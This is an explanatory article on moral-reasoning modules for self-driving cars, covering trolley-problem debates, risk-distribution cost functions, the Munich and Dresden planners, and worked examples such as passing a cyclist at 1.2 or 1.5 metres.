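# Moral-reasoning networks in self-driving cars, and whose values they should encode

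## What would a moral-reasoning network in a self-driving car be?

A moral-reasoning network is a proposed part of a self-driving car, a vehicle that drives without human supervision in at least some places and conditions. The network would judge possible driving actions by moral criteria: whom an action endangers, how badly, and whether it breaks a rule or a duty. Researchers have built several of these moral modules, usually as neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's instructions. Almost all have run only in simulation or on written scenarios.

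A self-driving car is behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-lane road, and a van is approaching in the opposite lane. The car can stay where it is, which delays its passenger and leaves the cyclist with a vehicle close behind. It can squeeze past inside its own lane, which puts most of the danger on the cyclist. Or it can swing out wide, which gives the cyclist room but exposes the van's driver and the car's own passenger to a head-on crash. Probably nobody gets hurt whichever it does, but each option shifts danger from one person to another, and the car's software has to choose. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this scene without the van, adapted from a real case in which Tesla's driving software stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road and a human driver overtook illegally.

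### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which separate pieces of software work in sequence. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) supply raw data. The perception module finds the cyclist and the van in that data and estimates their positions and speeds. The prediction module forecasts where both will be over the next several seconds. The planner then decides whether to pass the cyclist, and how closely, by choosing a trajectory, which is a path together with the speed at each point on it. The control layer turns the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

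Engineers increasingly merge these steps into an end-to-end system, which they train as a whole to turn sensor data into driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this shift to brittle connections between separate modules. A perception module may detect objects well and still fail to pass on what the planner needs. Many recent end-to-end systems still represent objects, maps and predicted movements, but training adjusts those representations to improve the final driving decision.

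Engineers can add a moral criterion to a separate planner. A network that goes straight from camera images to steering angles has no separate planner, so moral concern has to come in through the training or through a check on the network's output. Tesla replaced its modular code with a single network in 2024. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the old approach was easier to debug, but gave as one reason for the change that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A network that learns by copying human drivers doesn't need values written into code. It picks up whatever balance those drivers struck between cyclist, van and passenger, including their bad habits.

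Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also trains its model end to end, but its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes explicit representations of objects and road layout inside the model. Waymo (2026) also reports a separate onboard system that monitors every trajectory the main one proposes. The company has a commercial interest in arguing against reliance on a single network, as its head of onboard software did in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), with competitors in mind. The monitoring system is there for safety, not ethics, but it means that a commercial self-driving car already has a second program that checks the first one's plans.

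### Policy, reward and cost

A policy is a learned rule that maps the situation the car observes to an action. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that developers commonly train a policy in two stages. The policy first learns to imitate competent human drivers. Reinforcement learning then improves it by trial and error, largely in simulation. In this second stage, the policy acts and receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time.

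*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) gives a worked example of such numbers. Its simulated car earns 25 points for reaching its destination. It loses 15 for leaving the road, 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, with smaller adjustments for speed, progress and smoothness. These numbers already include moral judgements, since hitting a cyclist is penalised one and a half times as much as hitting a car, and the same as running off the road.

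"Cost" has two meanings in this field. In a planner, it is a penalty that the software computes on the road for each candidate trajectory, and the planner takes the trajectory with the lowest total. In the kind of training that Li and Okhrin use, called safe reinforcement learning, cost is a second number that the policy receives alongside the reward. The designers set a limit, η, and the training solves a constrained problem:

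maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ η.

The limit is separate from the reward because, with a reward alone, a policy can make up for endangering people by arriving sooner. The limit restricts that trade only on average, since it applies to the expected total and not to any single drive.

### Two ethical theories

The designer of a moral module has to decide what the numbers should measure, and most of the literature draws on two traditions. Utilitarian ethics judges actions by their total effect on everyone's welfare, which for cars usually means counting the people harmed. A utilitarian car behind the cyclist would add up the expected harm to the cyclist, the van's driver and the car's own passenger, then choose the trajectory with the smallest total, regardless of who would be harmed.

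Deontological ethics judges actions by duties and prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would reduce total harm. Its best-known form comes from Immanuel Kant, and the glossary of Stony Brook University's *Automotive Ethics Laboratory* lists one of his requirements: never use a person merely as a means to an end. A car with a duty not to push danger onto people who did nothing to create it might refuse to swing out towards the van, even if doing so would cause less harm overall.

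### Four places for a moral module

One place is the planner's cost. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that works in four steps. It generates many candidate trajectories and computes, for each, the risk to every road user, where risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person. It sorts the candidates by validity, and one of the tests is whether a candidate stays under a maximum acceptable risk. It calculates a total cost, which for valid trajectories is

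total cost = risk cost + comfort cost + mobility cost,

and it drives the cheapest trajectory in the best available class before starting again at the next time step. When no valid trajectory exists, comfort and mobility drop out and only risk counts. In one of their illustrations, overtaking a group of cyclists carries too much risk and the car stays behind, because staying behind is a valid alternative. The moral part of this planner is a formula that people wrote, although a neural network supplies the predictions that go into it. Anyone who disagrees with the formula can read it and say where.

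Moral concern can enter earlier, as a reward or a cost during training. In Li and Okhrin's method, the policy receives an ethical cost based on the risk to all road users and learns to choose a target position and speed, which conventional software then turns into a smooth path. The ethical cost has no role once the car is on the road, so an inspector could test the policy's behaviour but could not read a moral formula in the finished car.

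A third possibility is to leave the driving system unchanged and add a separate network that scores its options or overrides its choice. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of that name, designed to take over only when braking can no longer prevent a collision. Such a network would stay inactive behind the cyclist as long as the car could still brake in time, whereas one that scored every candidate trajectory would run constantly.

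A supervisor has less power than an overriding network, because it can reject a plan but cannot replace it. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, wrote one for the overtaking scene. It rates the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 on behalf of three parties:

- the policymaker's score is 1 while the car keeps to its own side and shrinks exponentially as the car moves across the centre line;
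- the cyclist's score falls when the car comes too close, and falls further the longer it stays there;
- the driver's score falls once the car has spent too long stuck behind the bicycle.

If a score drops below its threshold, the supervisor has the planner look for another trajectory. The scores also serve as an explanation, since they show whose interest prompted the change. Suryana and colleagues took the variables, such as passing distance and following time, from research on road users, but they chose an exponential curve for the scores partly for its simplicity and say that the thresholds and constants are adjustable.

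So a moral module doesn't have to be a network. Geisslinger's cost function and Suryana's scores are formulas written by hand, while Li and Okhrin's policy and the Ethical Decision Head are learned. The distinction between writing morality down and learning it predates all of these systems.

### Goodall's proposal

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could act morally in situations new to them. Programmers can give a machine moral principles, or the machine can learn from examples of human judgement. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen called these the top-down and bottom-up approaches. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, applied the distinction to cars in an early and detailed proposal. Goodall (2014) pointed out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that a human driver in a crash reacts on the spot, but an automated car follows logic written months or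 years before, so its designers cannot use lack of time as an excuse.

Goodall found problems with both top-down theories. Rules fail because computers follow them literally. A car told never to let a human come to harm could not brake hard to avoid a collision, since hard braking can cause whiplash. Maximising a total fails because it can penalise people for taking care. A car that minimised damage, if it had to hit one of two motorcyclists, would hit the one wearing a helmet.

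People have trouble putting their morals into words, a problem that learning from examples might avoid. Goodall compared this approach to machine translation, which made little progress with rules written by experts and much more with programs that learned from text. ALVINN, an early self-driving system from Carnegie Mellon University, had already learned to steer by watching a human driver for two minutes.

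He also warned that a network trained on drivers' behaviour may learn what people do rather than what they think is right. A driver might well push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save himself. If the training examples are too narrow, the network could learn morals that nobody intended. And because a neural network cannot explain its decisions, a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own customers that would show up only in long-run crash statistics.

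Goodall's answer was to combine the approaches in three phases:

1. Rules come first. Developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would agree on them openly, starting from points that few people dispute: injury is better than death, damage to property is better than injury, and vulnerable road users deserve the most protection. Where the rules conflict or run out, the car brakes and tries to evade.
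2. A neural network then learns from simulations and from recordings of crashes and near-crashes. People score the possible actions as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real emergency. The rules from the first phase stay in force as boundaries, and the network deals with the cases they do not cover.
3. Finally, the system has to account for its decisions in ordinary language. Goodall hoped that methods for extracting readable rules from neural networks would make this possible, while conceding that they were still at the research stage and would not capture every decision.

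He built none of this, and he wrote that the software for the second phase did not yet exist. But later researchers tried something close to his central idea, a network trained on human moral scores.

### Building the module and choosing its values

Goodall also described a simple version of the calculation a crashing car would have to make. For each trajectory, the car multiplies the severity of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. He thought the outcomes and probabilities were the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally. The later literature makes much the same division. Engineering and experiment are needed to find out whether a network can learn moral distinctions and apply them to new situations in time. Deciding which values the network should hold is a question about authority as much as about ethics, because the car's owner,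 the public, a moral principle and the law may each lead to a different answer. Asking people does not settle the question, since their preferences differ. Li and Okhrin cite the Moral Machine experiment, a survey about unavoidable crashes, as evidence that such preferences vary widely across cultures.

Knowing how to build a moral-reasoning network doesn't settle whose values it should encode. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) presents a planner that can either minimise the risk to one chosen road user or balance the risks to all of them. Balancing the risks reduced overall risk the most, but slightly increased the risk to the car itself. An owner who wanted to put their own safety first could use the same planner to minimise the risk to their car instead.

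Designers also build in values where they believe they are being neutral. Suryana and colleagues, in their version of the cyclist scene, compared staying behind the cyclist with overtaking at a small, medium or large distance, and gave equal weight to the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker. Overtaking at a small distance ranked first, although they describe it as showing limited concern for the cyclist, and staying behind ranked last. With other weights, a different trajectory ranked first.

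## Do self-driving cars face choices that call for moral judgement?

Most of the debate about ethics in self-driving cars concerns crashes in which somebody has to be hurt. Its examples come from the trolley problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Philippa Foot set out in 1967. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, retells two of her cases. In one, a trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can either stay on the track and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. In the other, a surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five. The problem is to explain why most people think the driver may turn but the surgeon may not operate, when both would be trading one life for five.

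Foot reasoned that the driver kills somebody either way, and that the duty not to kill five is stronger than the duty not to kill one. The surgeon has to choose between killing one person and letting five die, and Foot held that killing is worse. Judith Jarvis Thomson added cases in which the person choosing is not the driver. In one, a bystander can pull a switch that sends the trolley towards one person instead of five. In another, a man on a bridge can stop the trolley only by pushing someone else into its path. Frances Kamm later proposed a principle that permits pulling the switch but forbids the push, because the person pushed would die as the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a consequence of turning the trolley away.

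### From trolleys to cars

Philosophers compare several trolley cases to find out which differences matter morally, while writers on self-driving cars mostly take one case and ask what the car should do. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, gives three conditions for a trolley case: a collision is unavoidable, the agent can still choose who is harmed, and the agent knows the outcome of each action. His example is a car approaching a tunnel when a person appears in front of it. The car can run the person over or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger.

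In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan argued that self-driving cars would sometimes have to choose between two evils. In one of their cases, the car can kill five pedestrians or save them by killing its passenger. The Moral Machine survey then asked the public about many variants, changing the age, sex and number of the people at risk and whether they had obeyed the walk signal.

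The comparison between self-driving cars and trolley cases is inexact. According to lecture notes from the University of Colorado, Thomson's bystander can do nothing and merely allow five deaths, while a moving car seems to do harm whichever way it goes. That makes the car more like Foot's driver, who on Foot's account is permitted to steer toward the smaller group.

### The argument that dilemmas will not occur

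Many engineers think the whole discussion concerns something that won't happen. Keeling sets out their reasoning as an argument with two premises:

1. Trolley cases are relevant to what morality requires when harm is unavoidable and someone must choose who suffers it.
2. Self-driving cars will not meet dilemmas of that kind.
3. Therefore, trolley cases are irrelevant to the question of which values should guide a self-driving car.

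Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, defended the second premise from experience. He said his team's cars had driven millions of miles without ever having to pick between a stroller and a grandmother, as reported in Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016). Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports a stronger claim from David Twohig, a former Waymo director. He said engineers, unlike journalists and philosophers, don't discuss the trolley problem because they design the car never to get into such a situation and never to react too late.

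Twohig describes a design goal. A car can meet that goal perfectly in its own driving and still face a dilemma that another road user creates. In an example that Keeling traces to Goodall's 2014 paper, an oncoming bus on a two-lane bridge swerves into the car's lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge.

Chatham's millions of miles are also weak evidence about whether trolley cases occur. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* starts from an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, and calculates that even one trolley case every 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year. That rate is hypothetical, but if the real one is similar, a company that has driven a few million miles should expect to have seen none.

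Himmelreich also rejects the argument from rarity, since even rare cases will occur in the long run and the car will do something when they do. He thinks a better objection is that a car that cannot avoid a collision can rarely still choose between outcomes. If its systems have failed, it may be unable to choose. If they work and a pedestrian steps out, the outcome depends on speed. At low speed the car has time to choose, but swerving into a wall would probably only injure its passenger, while the pedestrian might die if hit. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car probably has too little control to choose who is harmed.

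He presents this as a worry that depends on engineering facts he cannot settle. Even if he is right, his low-speed case is still a dilemma, because whether a car may injure its own passenger to save a pedestrian's life is a moral question, even though it lacks the symmetry of a trolley case.

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, accepts that dilemmas might occur but argues that the car should respond to all of them by braking in a straight line. Davnall argues that this is always less risky than swerving because of how tyres grip and how little the car can know about the outcome. If so, the Ethical Decision Head, which acts only once braking is not enough, would have almost nothing to decide.

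### Keeling's replies

Keeling grants, for the sake of argument, that self-driving cars will never face a trolley case. To conclude that trolley cases are irrelevant, we would also have to assume that a case is relevant only if cars will actually face it, and he thinks this assumption is false. The ideal gas law describes particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but physicists still use the law to relate pressure, volume and temperature in real gases. He thinks trolley cases can similarly isolate the features of an action that make it right or wrong.

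Keeling applies this to a claim by Julian de Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks it is permitted to brake, so something else must matter too, presumably the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The example counts against the view that harm is the only consideration. It is less clear that it counts against de Freitas and his colleagues, because they called avoiding harm the main goal, which leaves room for others.

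A more technical objection is that the outcomes in trolley cases are known in advance, while a real car has only probabilities. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids hold that reasoning about risk differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk, which has the same form as Goodall's calculation for a crashing car, with moral value in place of severity. Trolley cases help to determine those moral values, which must be settled before anyone can calculate an expected value.

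This reply works, but it doesn't explain how to choose between risks. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, compare a one-in-two chance that one person dies with a one-in-three chance that two people die. A car that minimises expected deaths chooses the first option (0.5 expected deaths against about 0.67), while a car that minimises the chance of anybody dying chooses the second. Knowing that two deaths are worse than one doesn't settle which option is right. Keeling acknowledges that risk brings this extra problem, but trolley cases as he describes them don't help solve it.

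Some critics object that trolley cases assume a car that follows explicit rules, whereas engineers increasingly use neural networks. Keeling agrees that this is a problem for anyone who wants to turn trolley verdicts directly into a crash algorithm. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed one that compares everyone's chances of survival under each action and picks the action that gives the person least likely to survive the best chance. A car would rarely have data on those chances, or even on how many people were involved. But Keeling distinguishes a procedure for making decisions from an account of what makes a decision right. A design team can use such an account to judge a network's behaviour even if it plays no part in how the network makes decisions.

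Himmelreich's last objection is that people disagree deeply about these cases, so society needs a political compromise rather than a philosopher's answer. Keeling agrees that the public has to accept the result, but he denies that acceptance is enough, because a society could agree on an immoral rule. Someone who believes that the dilemmas are real can also leave them to politics. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reports that Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair do both in a book on self-driving cars, where they say that the public must decide whom to save.

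### Programming for one crash or for all driving

In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends argue that even if a trolley case shows that saving more lives is better, it doesn't follow that a self-driving car should hit one person instead of five. They use "optimists" for people who would copy trolley verdicts into cars, and "pessimists" for people who find trolley cases useless for deciding how cars should behave.

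They think it is easy to answer the pessimists' usual complaints that real crashes involve uncertainty and legal liability. A philosopher can imagine a switch that works only 80 per cent of the time, and can add liability to the story too. The optimists are mistaken about how engineers build the cars. A programmer shapes a learned system through its training examples, and examples that improve its behaviour in one situation may worsen it in another.

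Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible but disagree about a self-driving car's training data. One wants half of it to consist of unavoidable crashes, because the car must do the right thing when lives are at stake. The other wants no crash scenarios, because training on them could make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more crashes. If the second programmer is right about that effect, saving the most lives requires leaving crash scenarios out of the training data. The car may then hit five people in some rare crash where it could have hit one, but it will still have saved more lives overall.

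How widely this argument applies depends on whether training for crashes harms ordinary driving. Basl and Behrends offer no measurements, and they say they are not recommending either training plan. A separate network with its own training data, such as the Ethical Decision Head, might avoid much of the conflict, provided it did not take over when it shouldn't. The conflict is harder to avoid when one network does all the driving.

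The stated premise that trolley cases bear on unavoidable harm is correct, though trolley cases alone cannot settle what a car should do when harm is unavoidable. The other stated premise, that cars will never meet such dilemmas, is too strong. Pure trolley cases, with known outcomes and full control, will be extremely rare, but less clear-cut dilemmas will occur. The unstated premise, that imaginary cases are relevant only if they come true, is false. Basl and Behrends add that a principle drawn from a trolley case applies to the design of the whole car, and most of the car's driving will be uneventful.

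### Moral choices in ordinary driving

To never react too late, a car would have to slow down whenever somebody might step into the road. Deciding how much to slow down for a small chance of a pedestrian means weighing one person's safety against another's time. So keeping cars out of dilemmas, as Twohig promises, still requires a moral choice, but earlier in the drive.

By 2016, Goodall had argued for shifting the focus from trolley problems to risk management, and Himmelreich extends the idea beyond safety. He gives two reasons why ordinary driving raises moral questions for a machine but hardly seems to for a person. First, a human driver approaching a crosswalk knows what "slow down" means without working it out, but an engineer has to specify the behaviour or train the car to do it. Second, one driver's habits make little difference overall, whereas a manufacturer's choice governs every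 car with the same software at every crosswalk.

Letting the car copy human drivers would avoid specifying its behaviour, but Himmelreich cites studies finding that drivers' willingness to yield varies with the pedestrian's race and age. He also points out that damages for a death under American law depend partly on lost income, so a manufacturer that wanted to limit its liability would have reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

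A car faces a similar choice when it sets its speed past a school. Driving at 40 km/h instead of 30 saves six seconds over a 200-metre stretch, but it lengthens the braking distance by nearly 80 per cent, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A legal limit rules out some speeds and leaves the car to choose among the rest, whether on an empty Sunday or when children are leaving school. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026), an article largely sympathetic to driverless cars, mentions a Waymo vehicle that struck a child in January 2026.

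Self-driving cars sometimes have to choose between obeying a traffic rule and serving its purpose. In *Advancements In Self-Driving Cars*, the blogger thezvi complains that Waymo's cars have to obey the posted limit on freeways where human drivers do not, which he considers slower and more dangerous. He would let them match the average speed of traffic. That is a commentator's judgement, but the same conflict arises in the overtaking scene, where a car may have to cross a no-passing line to give the cyclist enough room.

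Other people's rule-breaking matters too. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) discusses a hypothetical from Chris Gerdes of Stanford in which a cyclist rides through a red light in front of a self-driving car. In nearly a dozen American states, cyclists may legally do this after slowing down and checking that it is safe. A car that gave less protection to people who break the rules would first have to determine which rules applied to them.

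### Thirty centimetres, a million times

These choices can be as small as how much room to give a cyclist. Suppose an empty self-driving car, on its way to collect a passenger, overtakes a cyclist while another car approaches with only its driver inside. The self-driving car can pass the cyclist at 1.2 metres or move 30 centimetres closer to the oncoming car. All the figures below are invented.

| Invented figures, per million passes | Passing at 1.2 m | Passing at 1.5 m |
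|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the cyclist | 5 | 2 |
| Cyclists killed, if 20% of those collisions are fatal | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Collisions with the oncoming car | 1 | 2 |
| Oncoming drivers killed, if 30% of those collisions are fatal | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total deaths | 1.3 | 1.0 |

On a single pass, the extra 30 centimetres lower the cyclist's risk of death from 1 in a million to 0.4 in a million and raise the oncoming driver's from 0.3 to 0.6 in a million. No driver would stop to think about differences that small. But over ten million passes, which a large fleet could make, six fewer cyclists and three more drivers would die with the wider margin.

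A utilitarian would move out, because that lowers the total risk. A deontologist might object that the oncoming driver's risk has doubled. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* gives a reason to move out despite this objection. It starts from equal shares of risk but allows larger shares for those who create the danger, and a car creates far more danger than a bicycle.

If collisions with the oncoming car were fatal 60 per cent of the time instead of 30, both distances would lead to 1.6 deaths per million passes. Counting deaths would then give no reason to prefer either distance, and the only question left would be who should bear the risk. The car could also stay behind the cyclist and avoid nearly all of the risk. If each wait took 20 seconds, a million of them would add up to about 5,600 hours.

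Krügel and Uhl mention the idea of treating repeated traffic situations like this as "statistical trolleys", since collisions that are unlikely on one occasion become unavoidable over many. The comparison is limited because nobody knows beforehand which cyclist or driver will die. Many people also cycle on some days and drive on others, so they would gain from the wider margin on one trip and lose on the next. Krügel and Uhl add that the comparison hides the trade-off between how likely a collision is and how bad it would be.

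Krügel and Uhl describe a Google patent for adjusting a car's position within its lane. The car might move away from a truck on one side even though this brings it closer to a small car on the other, or it might leave more room for vulnerable road users. The patent shows that engineers have treated lane position as a way to distribute risk, but it doesn't show that any car on the road behaves this way.

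To find out what the public would want, Krügel and Uhl showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and asked them to position it. The middle position made a collision least likely, and participants had to assume that any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more occupants, accepting a higher chance of a collision overall to make the worst one less likely. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the car. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a lone car occupant, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

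Participants made these choices on a screen, so they faced no real danger when they chose to risk their own lives. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, the preprint of the same study, Krügel and Uhl (2022) also report that 4,104 people took part and that they counted only those who answered both control questions correctly. This excluded more than half of the people who started, so the sample is a weaker guide to German opinion than its size suggests. Krügel and Uhl also respond to the view that moral dilemmas call only for emergency braking, arguing that ordinary driving distributes risk even when no emergency arises. Davnall's view of what to do in a crash, even if right, would not affect the choice between 1.2 and 1.5 metres.

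### What a moral module would have to decide

If unavoidable crashes are the main moral problem, a module has to compare harms to different people, decide whether killing is worse than letting die, and perhaps consider who caused the danger. It would do this very rarely and have almost no time to do it. If Davnall is right, the car would brake in a straight line and need no moral reasoning at that point.

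On Basl and Behrends's view, the important decision may come before the car drives, when the designers choose what to train it on. They might conclude that a special module for crashes would do more harm than good. Keeling's position requires someone to check whether the car's behaviour respects distinctions such as the one between killing and letting die, though it doesn't require a crash module either.

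A module for everyday risk would have far more to do. It would have to set passing distances and speeds, decide when to yield and when to make an exception to a rule, and weigh small dangers to several people against delay. In the cyclist scene, it would have to encode a judgement on whether 0.6 fewer cyclist deaths justify 0.3 more driver deaths, and apply that judgement on every pass.

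## Can moral concern be written as a cost that the car learns to keep low?

Researchers in Munich and Dresden have built systems that decide how to distribute danger among road users by minimising a single cost, which combines every road user's risk (the probability of a collision times its harm). The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built at the Technical University of Munich computes this cost as it drives, while EthicAR, the policy that Li and Okhrin trained in Dresden, learned beforehand to keep it low. Both reduced risk in simulation. But the cost includes weights for how much fairness matters compared with total risk, and changing one of them can reverse the car's choice.

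### Predicting a collision

The Munich planner estimates collision probabilities using a neural network's forecast of where other road users will go. The network gives a most likely path for each road user and a two-dimensional bell curve around each point on it, which is wide where the forecast is uncertain. Geisslinger and colleagues left out other uncertainties, such as mistakes in locating a cyclist or in controlling the car. They acknowledge that any bias in the risk model carries over into the ethical decision.

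Li and Okhrin use a similar network to forecast the paths of other vehicles. They had none for pedestrians and cyclists, so they took the paths that those people really followed in the recordings and added random noise. They then calculate the collision probability in two steps:

1. They draw a box around the car and a box around the other road user, place both at their most likely positions, and check whether the boxes overlap. Without an overlap, the probability is zero.
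2. If the boxes do overlap, they measure the distance D between the car and the other road user's forecast position, in units of the forecast's uncertainty. In two dimensions, their formula for the probability simplifies to P = e^(−D²/2). This gives 0.61 when D is 1, 0.14 when D is 2 and 0.01 when D is 3.

The first step saves a lot of computation, because most road users are nowhere near the car. It also misses some danger. If a cyclist's most likely path is clear of the car, the formula gives a risk of zero, even when the gap is ten centimetres and a slight wobble would cause a crash. It would rate passes at 1.2 and 1.5 metres as equally safe.

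### Estimating the harm

The harm in a collision depends mainly on how abruptly it changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, both groups calculate this change as

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two come together, and the fraction in front gives the lighter party the larger share of the change. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist takes about 94 per cent of it and the car 6 per cent.

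A second formula turns the change in speed into a harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area)).

This is an S-shaped curve, where harm rises slowly at low speeds and then more steeply. The term c_area adjusts for where the impact falls on the vehicle. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They measured harm as the probability of an injury that doctors would grade as serious or worse.

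Suppose the 1,500 kg overtaking car hits the 2,500 kg van head-on, with both travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). They close at 30 metres per second, so the car's velocity changes by 18.75 metres per second and the van's by 11.25. With Li and Okhrin's published constants (c₀ = 4.457 and c₁ = 0.177), and no adjustment for the area of impact, the harm is 0.24 for the car's passenger and 0.08 for the van's driver. If the probability of this collision is 0.1, their risks are 0.024 and 0.008.

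The Munich group made moral decisions in building the harm formula. They left out age, sex and quality of life, in line with ethics committees and the law in many countries. They also declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury, so a crash that would almost certainly kill and one that would almost certainly cause serious injury both score close to 1. Goodall, by contrast, listed "injury is better than death" among the rules that few people would dispute.

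The danger to each person changes over the several seconds a trajectory lasts. Both groups use its highest value as that person's risk, because the chances of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments aren't independent and can't simply be added. A car that comes close to a cyclist for an instant therefore gets the same score as one that stays equally close throughout.

The car estimates all of these figures itself. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* criticises existing planners for ignoring how risk differs between road users' perspectives. Each road user's estimate of risk depends on what they know, and a cyclist doesn't know what the car behind is about to do.

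### Combining everyone's risk

Once the car has a risk R for each of n people, it needs a rule for comparing one set of risks with another. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that no single principle is enough, and they add up several. EthicAR uses three of their terms:

- average risk = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n
- inequality = the differences in risk between every pair of people, added up and divided by the number of pairs
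- worst harm = (the largest H that any possible collision would cause)^γ, with γ at least 1

The total is

cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × inequality + w_M × worst harm.

The average is the utilitarian term, which counts a danger the same whoever bears it. The inequality term is meant to stop the car from lowering the average by putting a very high risk on one person. The worst-harm term ignores probability, so that a catastrophic but unlikely crash still counts.

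Harm is usually a much larger number than risk, because risk is harm multiplied by its probability, which is usually small. Raising harm to the power γ shrinks it. A worst harm of 0.24 becomes 0.058 when γ is 2 and 0.003 when γ is 4, so whoever picks γ decides how much unlikely disasters affect the car's choices.

Geisslinger and colleagues trace the worst-harm term to John Rawls, the philosopher who held that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. The connection is loose, because the term picks out the most severe collision, however improbable, and the person in that collision may not be the one in most danger overall. A planner that followed Rawls more closely might minimise the highest risk that any one person faces.

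### An example with two paths

Suppose a car can take path A or path B past three people, and the worst possible harm is the same on both. The risks are invented.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the first person | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Risk to the second person | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Risk to the third person | 0 | 0.03 |
| Average risk | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Inequality | 0.033 | 0 |

On path A the three differences are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.05, which average 0.033. If average risk has a weight of 1 and inequality has a weight of w, path A has a cost of 0.02 + 0.033w and path B has a cost of 0.03. The two costs are equal when w is 0.3, so the car takes path A if w is smaller and path B if it is larger.

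No crash data could show whether the right value is above or below 0.3, because people can agree on every probability and injury estimate and still disagree about which path to take. Path A exposes the three people to a third less danger in total, but one of them bears most of it. A utilitarian would take A, but someone who thinks the second person shouldn't carry five times the first person's risk might take B.

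Both groups ran their simulations with equal weights. In this example, that seemingly neutral choice sets w to 1, far above the switching point, so the car accepts 50 per cent more total risk to spread it evenly.

They can also produce a result that hardly anyone would defend. Suppose path B is blocked and the alternative to A is path C, on which all three people have a risk of 0.05. The car takes C because its cost is 0.05 and A's is 0.053, even though C is worse for the first and third people and no better for the second. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. In this example, the car chooses C whenever w is above 0.9.

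### Responsibility and the limit on risk

Another term in the Munich cost reduces the weight of a person's risk when that person is responsible for the danger. Each road user gets a responsibility score r between 0 and 1, and the planner subtracts r × R from the cost, where R is the risk to that person. The score must stay below 1, because at 1 the planner would ignore the risk to that person entirely.

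A road user can be responsible for a collision in three ways. The first is breaking the rules, so the planner works out the area each road user can reach physically and legally, and a collision outside that area counts as their responsibility. The second is driving a heavy vehicle, which gives every motorist a small responsibility score however carefully they drive. The third is having had more room to avoid the crash, as the driver behind does in a rear-end collision. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the responsibility term will also deter pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars they know will stop.

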